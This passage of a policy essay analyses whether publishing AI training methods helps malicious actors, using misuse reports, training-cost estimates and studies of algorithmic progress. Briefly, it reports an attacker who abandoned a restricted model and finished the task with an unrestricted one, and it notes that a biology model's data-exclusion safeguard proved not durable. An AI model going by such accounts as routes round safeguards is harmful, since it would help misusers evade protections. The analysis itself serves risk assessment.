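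Both companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and Flashpoint's report recommends that readers buy the kind of monitoring it offers. That is a reason to look for evidence from someone who saw the systems themselves, and a small amount of such evidence exists.

Anthropic found a consultant in Mali who had used Claude to write surveillance software for the state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks, and a language model running on local machines writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the system because it no longer depended on Claude. In another case, a Chinese defence researcher ran a private model on an internal network and connected it to software for planning attacks on air defences. Biasini reports that one attacker gave up on a restricted model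 and completed the task with an unrestricted version.

Malicious actors do run models privately, and Flashpoint is right that no AI developer can then monitor or stop them. But Anthropic mentions no training by the consultant or the defence researcher, and the attacker in Talos's logs just switched models. These people needed the weights, which somebody else had already produced. A developer that released its weights but kept its training method secret would not have hindered them.

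### What the reports miss

An AI developer sees only the misuse of its own service. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) has the largest collection of individual cases, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80 per cent of these actors had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cases give detailed evidence of how hackers use Claude, but they cannot be used to estimate how many hackers do so. The sample is not random even among banned accounts, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify the activity.

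Anthropic's banned accounts would include no malicious actors who fine-tune private models and never use a commercial service, even if half of all malicious actors did this. Talos's logs have a similar gap. Talos looked for files that cloud-based tools leave behind, so its collection covers only people who used such a tool and were careless enough to leave the files where Talos could get them.

More capable actors leave far fewer traces on forums, as Check Point Research notes. The same problem limited OpenAI's search for misuse of GPT-2. Someone who has successfully fine-tuned a model has little reason to post about it. Flashpoint makes a similar point about criminals who no longer need the forums, but their silence makes its claim harder to verify, because they would also be silent if they had lost interest in custom models or were satisfied with commercial ones.

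Investigators will rarely be able to tell from a piece of malware whether a commercial, downloaded or fine-tuned model helped to write it, because they can miss the use of AI altogether. Check Point at first attributed VoidLink to a team of professionals, and learned that one person had written it with an AI tool only because the developer accidentally exposed the planning files. Better evidence would have to come from the attackers' own systems. Police who seize a criminal's computer, or researchers who obtain a leaked service as the Russian team did, could look for weight files and training records and compare the weights with public models.

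Anthropic's selection of cases is another source of bias. The company says its 37 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so the share that involved training can't be used to estimate the share among all malicious users of Claude. It is probably too high, because a team that trains its own drone classifier is more notable than a fraudster who wants an email translated.

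The gaps matter more for fine-tuning than for pretraining. One person can fine-tune a downloaded model on a rented machine, tell nobody and use it for months, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that few people do it. Pretraining a large language model is much harder to hide because of its scale. The people doing it would probably also ask a commercial coding assistant for help, and Anthropic noticed when the drone team did so and when the Chinese company SenseTime used Claude to monitor its training runs.

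## Could malicious actors afford to use a published training method?

Most malicious actors could not pay for a frontier training run, even with complete instructions. The largest criminal and terrorist groups in RAND's table have about $1 million for an operation, and a frontier run costs hundreds of times as much. The richest states can pay. Whether actors between these extremes can pay depends mostly on how quickly training gets cheaper. However, some harmful uses need only a small, specialised model, which almost anyone can afford to train.

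### What a frontier run costs

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, has made one of the few detailed estimates of what it costs to train an AI model. Its *Grok 4 training resources* puts the cost of training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, at $490 million. The estimate multiplies 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's widely used H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, which adds the chips' loss of value to the electricity bill, gives the same total. However, Epoch AI inferred the number of chip-hours from vague public statements by xAI, and an error in that number would affect both calculations.

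Other evidence points to a similar order of magnitude. *The price of the frontier*, by Poleg, includes a chart of Epoch AI's data in which the most expensive training run known by July 2026 cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. Some leading models cost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a message from Anthropic reproduced by Willison (2025). Even that is tens of times the criminal group's budget.

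Renting chips has also become more expensive. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* (2026) reports that renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 and later approached $3. At $3 an hour, Grok 4's chip-hours would cost about $740 million.

All these figures cover training the finished model, which is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their research spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange. For each company, they estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models it released over about a year.

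| Company | Research spending on compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The rest of the money went on experiments at various scales, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never released. A published method replaces some of this exploration, since a reader who knows what worked can skip many of the experiments that showed what didn't. Even with a perfect description of the method, though, a newcomer who avoided most of OpenAI's $5 billion in spending might still have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on the final training run.

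Denain and Wu looked for evidence that followers save in this way. If they do, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if its video models are left out of the final runs, so the evidence from the three companies is inconclusive.

Besides buying chips, developers have to pay research staff. In older estimates, Epoch AI's *Rising costs training frontier AI models* attributed 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff and most of the rest to hardware.

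### Why DeepSeek's $5.6 million is misleading

The best-known counterexample is DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It performed about as well as leading American models on several tests, and DeepSeek reported that training it cost only $5.6 million. If that were the cost of building a frontier model from scratch, many more organisations could afford to build one.

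DeepSeek got the figure by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said this excluded the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one ingredient of a method to test whether it matters, and a developer may run many of them before a large training run. The figure also leaves out researchers' salaries, since it covers only chip rental.

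Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put DeepSeek's total spending at well over $500 million on hardware and around $1.6 billion on servers. These sums overstate the cost of one model, because a company uses the same machines for many models and to serve its customers. The full cost of DeepSeek-V3 is therefore somewhere between $5.6 million and the cost of all the company's machines.

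The low figure is more relevant, however, to someone who already has the method. DeepSeek published much of its method, so a competent team that repeated the run without mistakes might pay close to $5.6 million. That is within the $10 million budget that RAND assigns to leading state-sponsored hacking groups, but almost six times the budget of the largest criminal gangs. One failed attempt would roughly double the cost. Criminals who stole cloud computing instead would have to use 1,000 chips for nearly four months without the owner noticing.

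Malicious actors have no reason to repeat DeepSeek's training run, because DeepSeek also released the weights. The cost of repeating a run matters only when a developer publishes its method in detail but keeps the weights private.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Training gets cheaper every year, so an actor who can't afford today's frontier model may be able to afford an equally good one later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. An actor invests a sum of money $i$. The price of hardware determines how many operations $b$ the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines the performance $p$ that those operations produce:

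$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i)).$$

Both functions increase over time, $f_h$ because chips get cheaper and $f_a$ because methods get better. An outsider can get a better $f_a$ by using a published training method instead of doing the research.

The improvement makes it cheaper to reach a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The improvement also lets everyone who trains models get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. They borrowed this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to methods that need less data.

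Image recognition shows how strong the access effect can be. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Language models have become cheaper to train too. The computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and in 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

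If everyone has the same training methods, those who spend more get better performance at any given time, so large investors still reach new abilities first. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance, which nobody can reach at first. As training becomes more efficient, a frontier developer passes that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the frontier developer has moved on to abilities that neither of the others can reach.

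Frontier developers should therefore usually encounter a dangerous ability before malicious actors can train a model that has it, giving them time to prepare defences, for example by using the better model to find and fix software flaws. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this will work everywhere. In biology, a stronger model may not find a cure for a biological threat that a weaker model helped design. Tucker and colleagues thought that the net effect on misuse would depend on whether attackers or defenders gained more, and on how quickly defenders adopted what was available.

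Well-resourced labs' lead also matters less where extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this point a performance ceiling, and handwritten digit recognition reached one about twenty years ago. A fraudster who needs a convincing email gains nothing from a model that can also prove theorems. At a ceiling, better training methods benefit the leading labs less but still let more actors afford the same performance, so poorer actors catch up.

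In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that all actors have the same methods, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. They relax each assumption later in the paper. In practice, the leaders' budgets have risen fastest, which widens their lead. The leaders also have better methods, because they no longer publish them all. Publishing a method brings the world closer to the assumption that all actors have the same methods. It lets poorer actors train as efficiently as the leaders, though still on smaller budgets.

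The third assumption is far from true for malicious actors, who mostly use models that other people trained. They usually gain an ability when somebody sells access to a model that has it or releases the model's weights, which may be years before they could afford to train such a model themselves.

The first model known to have taken more than $10^{26}$ operations to train was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Model counts* projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts are only a rough measure of how quickly access to large-scale training is spreading, because growing budgets explain part of the increase and one company can train several of the models.

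### How long would a group with $100,000 have to wait?

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train today. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the necessary computation threefold each year, and that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, which is a factor of about 1.4 a year. Together they make training about 4.2 times cheaper each year. If $C$ is today's cost, $B$ a group's budget and $r$ the yearly factor, the group has to wait

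$$t = \frac{\ln (C/B)}{\ln r}$$

years. A group with $100,000 needs the price to fall a thousandfold, which takes about 4.8 years.

Suppose a lab then publishes a method that cuts the computation by a further factor of three and that nobody outside the lab would otherwise have found. The model now costs $33 million, and the group can afford it after about 4.0 years instead of 4.8, roughly nine months sooner. A rival lab with $100 million benefits immediately, because it can train today as though it had $300 million.

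The calculation supports the objection, but less strongly for better-funded actors. For a state-sponsored hacking group with $10 million, the trick cuts the wait from about 19 months to ten. The head start is still nine months, but that is nearly half of the group's original wait.

The example is most sensitive to how fast algorithms improve. The threefold figure, which RAND also cites, comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It analyzed 231 models and estimated that the computation needed halves every eight months, with an uncertainty interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar rate in the falling price of running open models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, but it measured the cost of running models, not training them.

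Estimates of how fast training methods improve differ widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the model's size are held constant. That leaves out much of what a developer can improve. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), is about tenfold a year when better data and post-training are included, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used and earlier studies, including one of his own, assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time.

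The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for strict limits on AI development, estimated a still higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper measures how fast the smallest training run that achieves a given score has shrunk since 2023. It shrank 16-fold or about 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method, and the author expected about 20-fold for the following year. This measure is the most relevant here because it concerns the cost of copying an ability that someone else already has.

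The estimate probably overstates the fall, because later developers may have tuned their models to the tests and reasoning models shift some of the cost from training to use. A critic in the comments on the full post argued that the high figures came from two models that used unusually large amounts of computation, but withdrew that objection after the author left both out and still got 16-fold by one average and 44-fold by the other.

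The table repeats the calculation with four of these rates, keeping the same assumption about hardware.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Source of the rate | Wait with $100,000 | Head start from the published trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 8.5 years | 16 months |
| 3-fold | Epoch AI, for 2012 to 2023 | 4.8 years | 9 months |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 2.6 years | 5 months |
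| 20-fold | MIRI, for catching up | 2.1 years | 4 months |

When methods improve quickly, keeping one of them secret delays outsiders for less time. But the yearly rate of improvement partly depends on publication. Outsiders' costs fall partly because they read papers, and also because they hire people from other labs, copy products and train on stronger models' outputs. If all the leading labs stopped publishing and this reduced outsiders' yearly gain from threefold to 1.6-fold, the group with $100,000 would wait 3.7 years longer, nearly five times the delay from keeping the single trick secret. The size of the reduction is invented, but the example shows how secrecy across the field could delay small actors by years even though no single paper helps them much. This gives some support to Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to ask what the whole field should do.

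Hardware rents rose in 2026, so a group that rents can't count on prices falling every year, as the waiting times assume. The trick's threefold saving might also be smaller in a small run than in a large one (see "Do architecture and scaling discoveries help small developers or large ones?"). And after 4.8 years the group would have a model equal to today's, when it could very likely download a better one.

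The second premise is false for a wealthy hostile state, which does not have to wait. RAND's highest budget, $1 billion for a top-priority operation, would pay for Grok 4's final training run twice. Such a state may be short of chips rather than money. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 (*Our latest work*) that Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If a government can't buy more chips at any price, a method that triples what it gets from its existing chips is worth far more than the money it saves.

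### The skill that papers leave out

Someone who can pay for the computation must still be able to carry it out. Pilz and colleagues note that a large supply of chips doesn't guarantee a powerful model, because training at scale is hard to engineer. A team has to divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a delay in one place leaves the other chips idle.

Denain and Wu's cost formula shows how expensive this can be:

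$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of operations}}{\text{chip's top speed per hour} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{rent per chip-hour}.$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that a team gets in practice. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of between 15 and 35 per cent for pretraining. A team at the bottom of that range pays 2.3 times as much as a team at the top for the same computation. An inexperienced group could therefore lose most of the trick's threefold saving.

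People learn much of the relevant skill by doing the work and seldom write it down. For example, if the prediction error suddenly jumps three weeks into a training run, an experienced engineer may be able to tell whether to ignore it, change a setting, replace a faulty machine or go back to an earlier copy of the weights. A paper usually reports the settings that finally worked, with little about the earlier problems.

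Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that efficiency gains were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. One possible explanation is that the important knowledge is in people's heads. But labs had also stopped publishing, which left few other routes and would explain the pattern equally well.

The Brown University students' copy of GPT-2 suggests that working code can convey a lot of tacit knowledge, at least for a small model. Code for a frontier run would probably convey less, since much of it would be specific to the original developer's machines.

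AI agents could lower the barrier further by turning a written method into a working training run. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025) tested a similar task by giving agents 20 recent machine-learning papers and requiring them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the results. The best agent earned 21 per cent of the available credit. On three of the papers, researchers with doctoral training in machine learning earned about 41 per cent after 48 hours, so the task was hard for specialists too.

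*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), from researchers at Meta and several universities, is an even closer match. It draws on a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. Each AI agent received the code behind one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. The agents struggled even with a detailed description of the change.

Both tests used models that are now well over a year old, and agents have improved greatly since then. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that people at OpenAI who use AI when writing code for Codex, the company's coding agent, completed a very demanding piece of code on about 2 per cent of working days in spring 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. VoidLink, the malware framework that one developer wrote with a commercial assistant, shows that malicious actors get some of the same help.

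Agents still do not fully replace a skilled employee. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its staff. Epoch AI's work is research and data analysis, so the result is only weak evidence about whether agents can train models. Each direct test of whether an agent can manage a frontier run would cost as much as the run itself.

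These results suggest that agents will help most with small training jobs, where a mistake costs a few dollars and the agent can try again. An actor with $5,000 also has more need of that help, because it can't hire engineers as an actor with $500 million for a frontier run can. As agents improve, people will be able to use written methods they could not have understood, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's "script kiddie" case. Lack of skill could then stop being a barrier to using cheap methods well before malicious actors can afford expensive ones.

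### Narrow models that are cheap to train

The second premise is weakest for models that do one job, such as the Russian freelancers' drone classifier, because they can cost very little to train. They may also need very little data. Tucker and colleagues cite a system from around 2019 that could make a fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames of film.

Cheap specialised models cause the most worry in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that some of them could aid the development of weapons without needing much computing power. To show how little such models can need, they cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has many beneficial uses. An early version took about $10^{20}$ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's total. Using Denain and Wu's formula, with 25 per cent utilisation and a rent of $3 an hour, that comes to about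 110 hours on one modern chip, or $340. As with DeepSeek-V3, this figure excludes the cost of the researchers and their earlier experiments.

Other biological models are much larger. The Arc Institute in California and its partners released Evo 2 in 2025, a model that learned to predict DNA sequences much as language models learn to predict text. They trained its largest version, which has 40 billion weights, on about nine trillion letters of DNA. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per letter, that took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which would cost around $7 million on the same assumptions. That is too expensive for a criminal group but not for a modest government programme.

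Neither sum is much of a barrier in practice, because biologists usually share their models. In a 2025 index of AI tools for biology, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe found that about 60 per cent of the tools they rated most susceptible to misuse were fully open. Evo 2's developers released its weights, code and training data. As a precaution, they had excluded from that data the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on such viruses. Later tests on the released weights showed that this protection was not durable.

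Withholding a training method for a biological model achieves little when so much is already public. The data may matter more. Pilz and colleagues note that performance in many specialised fields depends largely on high-quality data, and Tucker and colleagues note that measurements from medical tests and experiments are expensive to collect. A small group can find a suitable algorithm in scientific papers, but it can't produce years of laboratory measurements by itself. Evo 2's developers applied this reasoning when they restricted the data and published the method.

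Malicious actors would also need laboratory skill, which neither the method nor the data provides. A biological model produces a prediction or a design on a computer. Making anything from it takes equipment, materials and practical experience, and much of that experience is tacit, like the engineer's. For a small group without a laboratory, this is probably a greater obstacle than the cost of training a model. A state weapons programme already has the laboratory and the staff, so a better design model would help it more than it would help a terrorist cell, even though the cell could afford to train one.

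## Do architecture and scaling discoveries help small developers or large ones?

The hypothetical trick in the previous section cut the cost of training to a third for runs of any size. With many real discoveries, the savings depend on the size of the run, and some save little in a small run but a great deal in a large one. If most advances in architecture and scaling are like this, publishing them mainly helps developers who can pay for large runs.

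### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as a function of the size of the run. Suppose a developer uses the old method and $C$ operations to reach some level of performance. If the new method reaches the same level with only

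$$\frac{C}{f(C)}$$

operations, then $f(C)$ is the gain at that size. An improvement is scale-independent if $f(C)$ is the same for every $C$, and scale-dependent if it changes with $C$.

For example, suppose a lab publishes a method with a gain of 3 in a $100 million run, and the gain halves each time the budget shrinks tenfold.

| Cost with the old method | Gain | Cost of the same performance with the new method |
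|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 3 | $33 million |
| $10 million | 1.5 | $6.7 million |
| $1 million | 0.75 | $1.3 million |
| $100,000 | 0.375 | $267,000 |

A gain below 1 is a loss, so anyone spending less than about $2.6 million is better off with the old method. A group with $100,000 still benefits in the long run through the access effect. But the new method doesn't improve the models the group can train today, while the lab saves $67 million immediately.

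### Experiments on very small models

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, set out to explain Epoch AI's estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. They put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

The MIT team began with ablation experiments on a transformer of only 3.6 million weights, measuring how much computation each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Rearranging normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a manageable size, gave the largest saving, reducing the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older optimiser, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights)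 made little difference.

Together, the changes produced a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. The team compared its modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design for language before the transformer appeared in 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. For four changes that researchers made to the transformer after 2017, the product was 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. The team attributes this to components being designed to fit one another. A Ford Model T's engine would do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributes.

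Someone who combines methods from ten papers, each reporting a modest gain, can't expect the gains to multiply. A complete recipe is more useful than a list of methods because it shows which ones work together.

None of this comes close to 22,000. The team then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and fitted the kind of curve that OpenAI had used to predict GPT-4's loss, $L = aC^b + c$. The exponent $b$ was −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's error falls faster as the run grows. Setting the two errors equal gives

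$$C_{\text{transformer}} \propto C_{\text{LSTM}}^{\,0.067/0.093} = C_{\text{LSTM}}^{\,0.72}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(C) \propto C^{0.28}.$$

With this exponent, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. The team estimated this advantage at 7.9-fold for a fairly high prediction error, 29-fold for a lower one and about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets.

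Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit depends on scale, a correction to the rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law that put most of any extra computation into a larger model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the choice of rule made little difference in runs of the size Kaplan's group had tested, but that at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, typical for a notable model in 2023, the older rule wasted nearly three-quarters of the computation. The new rule was therefore 3.7 times as efficient at that scale.

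At that budget, the extrapolated gain is 352-fold from the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla correction and 2.6-fold from everything else. These multiply to about 3,360, and the first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ operations, the total gain over the same period was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that the team attributes to hardware over a decade. The team concluded that new algorithms had helped developers with large computing budgets far more than those with small ones.

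### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had about a fiftieth as many weights as GPT-2. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the team inferred gains at budgets about 100,000 times larger than those of its own runs, and that the tendency of gains to grow with scale might change with scale. In a sensitivity test, the team widened or narrowed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In a cruder version of the same test, it ranged from 17 to more than two million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the logarithmic gain throughout, so the claim that large runs gained more is much better supported than any figure for how much more.

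The comparison may also understate what LSTMs can do. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers at large scale and hardly any time tuning LSTMs that way, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM reaches a lower training loss than a transformer with the same amount of computation. The steep slope therefore describes the LSTMs of the 2010s and may not be inherent to their basic design.

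*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) has since independently supported one part of the finding, that architecture research has done little for small runs. Patel and Han recreated published recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025, starting with GPT-2's, and used them to train models with up to $10^{19}$ operations. Six years of changes to the model and its training settings cut the necessary computation only 3.7-fold, while better data cut it 12-fold (see "What does publishing the training data mixture give away?"). Their result can't show whether the same research did more for large runs, because they did not train any large models either.

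They suggest, however, that compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure the main benefit of the research, which was to make large runs possible. As models and clusters grow, memory runs out and the weight adjustments can suddenly explode or vanish. Much architecture research went into preventing these problems. A developer who never trains on thousands of chips doesn't have them, and so has no use for the solutions.

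A criminal group with $100,000 could afford a run on the "large" side of Gundlach and colleagues' comparison. At $3 an hour per chip and 25 per cent utilisation, as assumed earlier, $10^{16}$ operations cost about three cents and $10^{19}$ about $34. The 2023 budget at which the gain reaches 3,360 would now cost about $44,000. The group therefore already has the full historical benefit of the transformer and of Chinchilla, both long public. For a new discovery, the relevant comparison is between that group's run and one costing 5,000 times as much. None of these experiments comes close to the size of the larger run, so the case that new methods favour frontier labs over well-funded criminals depends on the trend continuing.

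### What 809 released models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, avoided the problem of tiny models by studying real ones. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training computation and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted the equation

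$$\ln \frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the score, corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side converts it to log-odds, which, unlike scores, don't flatten out near 0 or 100 per cent. $\beta_c \log_{10} C$ is the effect of training computation, $\delta_t$ is the progress shared by all developers in a given period, $\nu_j$ is developer $j$'s consistent advantage or disadvantage relative to others, and $\varepsilon$ is everything specific to one model.

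Dividing any of the last three terms by $\beta_c$ converts it into a compute-equivalent gain. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, and $\delta_t$ rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, so shared progress was equivalent to a $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5-fold, increase in compute. Nearly all of that rise came before the second half of 2024.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance to computation. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the computation used for the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. That growth alone would have raised the top score by more than it actually rose. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation GPT-4.5 took, so the researchers used an outside estimate, but computation remained the largest factor when they excluded such models.

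Below the frontier, technique mattered much more. The smallest training run by a major developer that reached a score of 15 per cent shrank 50-fold, from $10^{23.1}$ to $10^{21.4}$ operations, or from about $430,000 to $8,500 at the prices above. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally. The most efficient developers needed about a sixtieth of the computation that small developers typically needed for the same score. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the efficiency range used computation 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Mertens and colleagues warn that cheaper models also lower costs for malicious actors, though not necessarily for the most advanced abilities.

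The phrase "secret sauce" is a little misleading, because $\nu_j$ combines the effects of secrets with those of published techniques that other developers lack the data or engineers to use. $\nu_j$ also covers far more than architecture. DeepSeek, which is known for its architectural work, was only 2.3 times as efficient as the small developers, while Microsoft was about 60 times as efficient as them. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic training data can do, so data probably explains much of Microsoft's lead.

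The 50-fold fall has a similar explanation. Its end point is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one to imitate the original. The count of $10^{21.4}$ operations appears to cover only the imitation training. Someone with $8,500 and a perfect description of Nvidia's method would still need a larger model to start from, although an open-weight one would work.

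### Do the two studies disagree?

Gundlach and colleagues found that large developers gained most from better algorithms, while Mertens and colleagues found that technique matters most for small, cheap models. These findings seem to have opposite implications for what to keep secret, mostly because the studies measured different things.

Gundlach and colleagues studied mainly architecture and training settings, and judged them by prediction error in pretraining. Mertens and colleagues' terms for time, developer and model include everything that raises a test score without raising the number of operations, including data, fine-tuning and imitation of stronger models. Many of these techniques work well in small models. So architecture discoveries could help large developers more, even if training technique as a whole greatly helps small ones.

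The two studies also measured different things. A developer at the frontier tries to beat the best existing score, usually by spending more. Someone who wants to reach a fixed score can wait while others find cheaper ways to get there. Technique can therefore explain little of the improvement in the best scores and still explain most of the fall in the cost of reaching a fixed one. The meaning of "small" also differs, since Minitron's last stage took thousands of times as much computation as any run in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

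If recent discoveries were scale-dependent, $\beta_c$ should have risen over time, but Mertens and colleagues found only a slight rise that was not statistically significant. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a slope a quarter steeper, and all the leading models in their data were already transformers, so the test doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs. The result is weak evidence that no discovery between 2022 and early 2025 favoured large runs as strongly as the transformer had.

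Neither study covers the newest methods. Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, whose use of reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress since. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes reinforcement learning as probably scale-dependent too, but finds no conclusive evidence.

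The differences in method also explain why estimates of the pace of progress vary so much. In another estimate, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the resources needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The table converts each estimate to a yearly gain.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
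| Patel and Han | Model and training settings, runs of up to $10^{19}$ operations | 1.24-fold |
| Patel and Han | The same, with better data | 1.57-fold |
| Forethought, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results | Runs fixed at $10^{18}$ operations | 1.9-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Runs that grow each year, as notable models did | 2.1-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Reaching GPT-2's prediction error | 2.5-fold |
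| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023 to 2025 | About 3.5-fold |

The low figures describe what someone with a small, fixed budget gains from changes to the model alone. RAND's threefold figure is closer to what a developer gains when its budget grows every year, so it overstates how quickly architecture research improves the models a small group can train.

The price of a GPT-2-quality model has fallen from about $43,000 to $73. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, roughly attributes a 6-fold drop to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 2.5-fold to software tuned to particular chips and 5-fold to better learning algorithms. He has no experience of training language models and calls the figures a sanity check, but they fit Patel and Han's experiments. In both accounts, architecture is a minor part of what made small models cheap.

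### Which details are worth most, and to whom

The recent architecture change with the best evidence of a gain that grows with scale is mixture-of-experts. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them, so a developer can add weights without adding much computation. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a twofold gain at every scale, based on earlier papers. Forethought argues that this was too low, and that Gundlach and colleagues therefore understate how much progress depends on scale.

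Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) support that criticism in *Towards Greater Leverage*. At Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, they trained more than 300 models and found that the gain from mixture-of-experts grows steadily with the computing budget. Their formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain at $10^{22}$ operations. Unlike Gundlach and colleagues, they tested the extrapolation by training a larger pair of models on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model, which used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights for each token, slightly outperformed a conventional model with 6.1 billion weights and needed about a seventh of the computation. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Forethought cites another study that puts it at 20-fold for a smaller run, but both studies find that it grows with scale.

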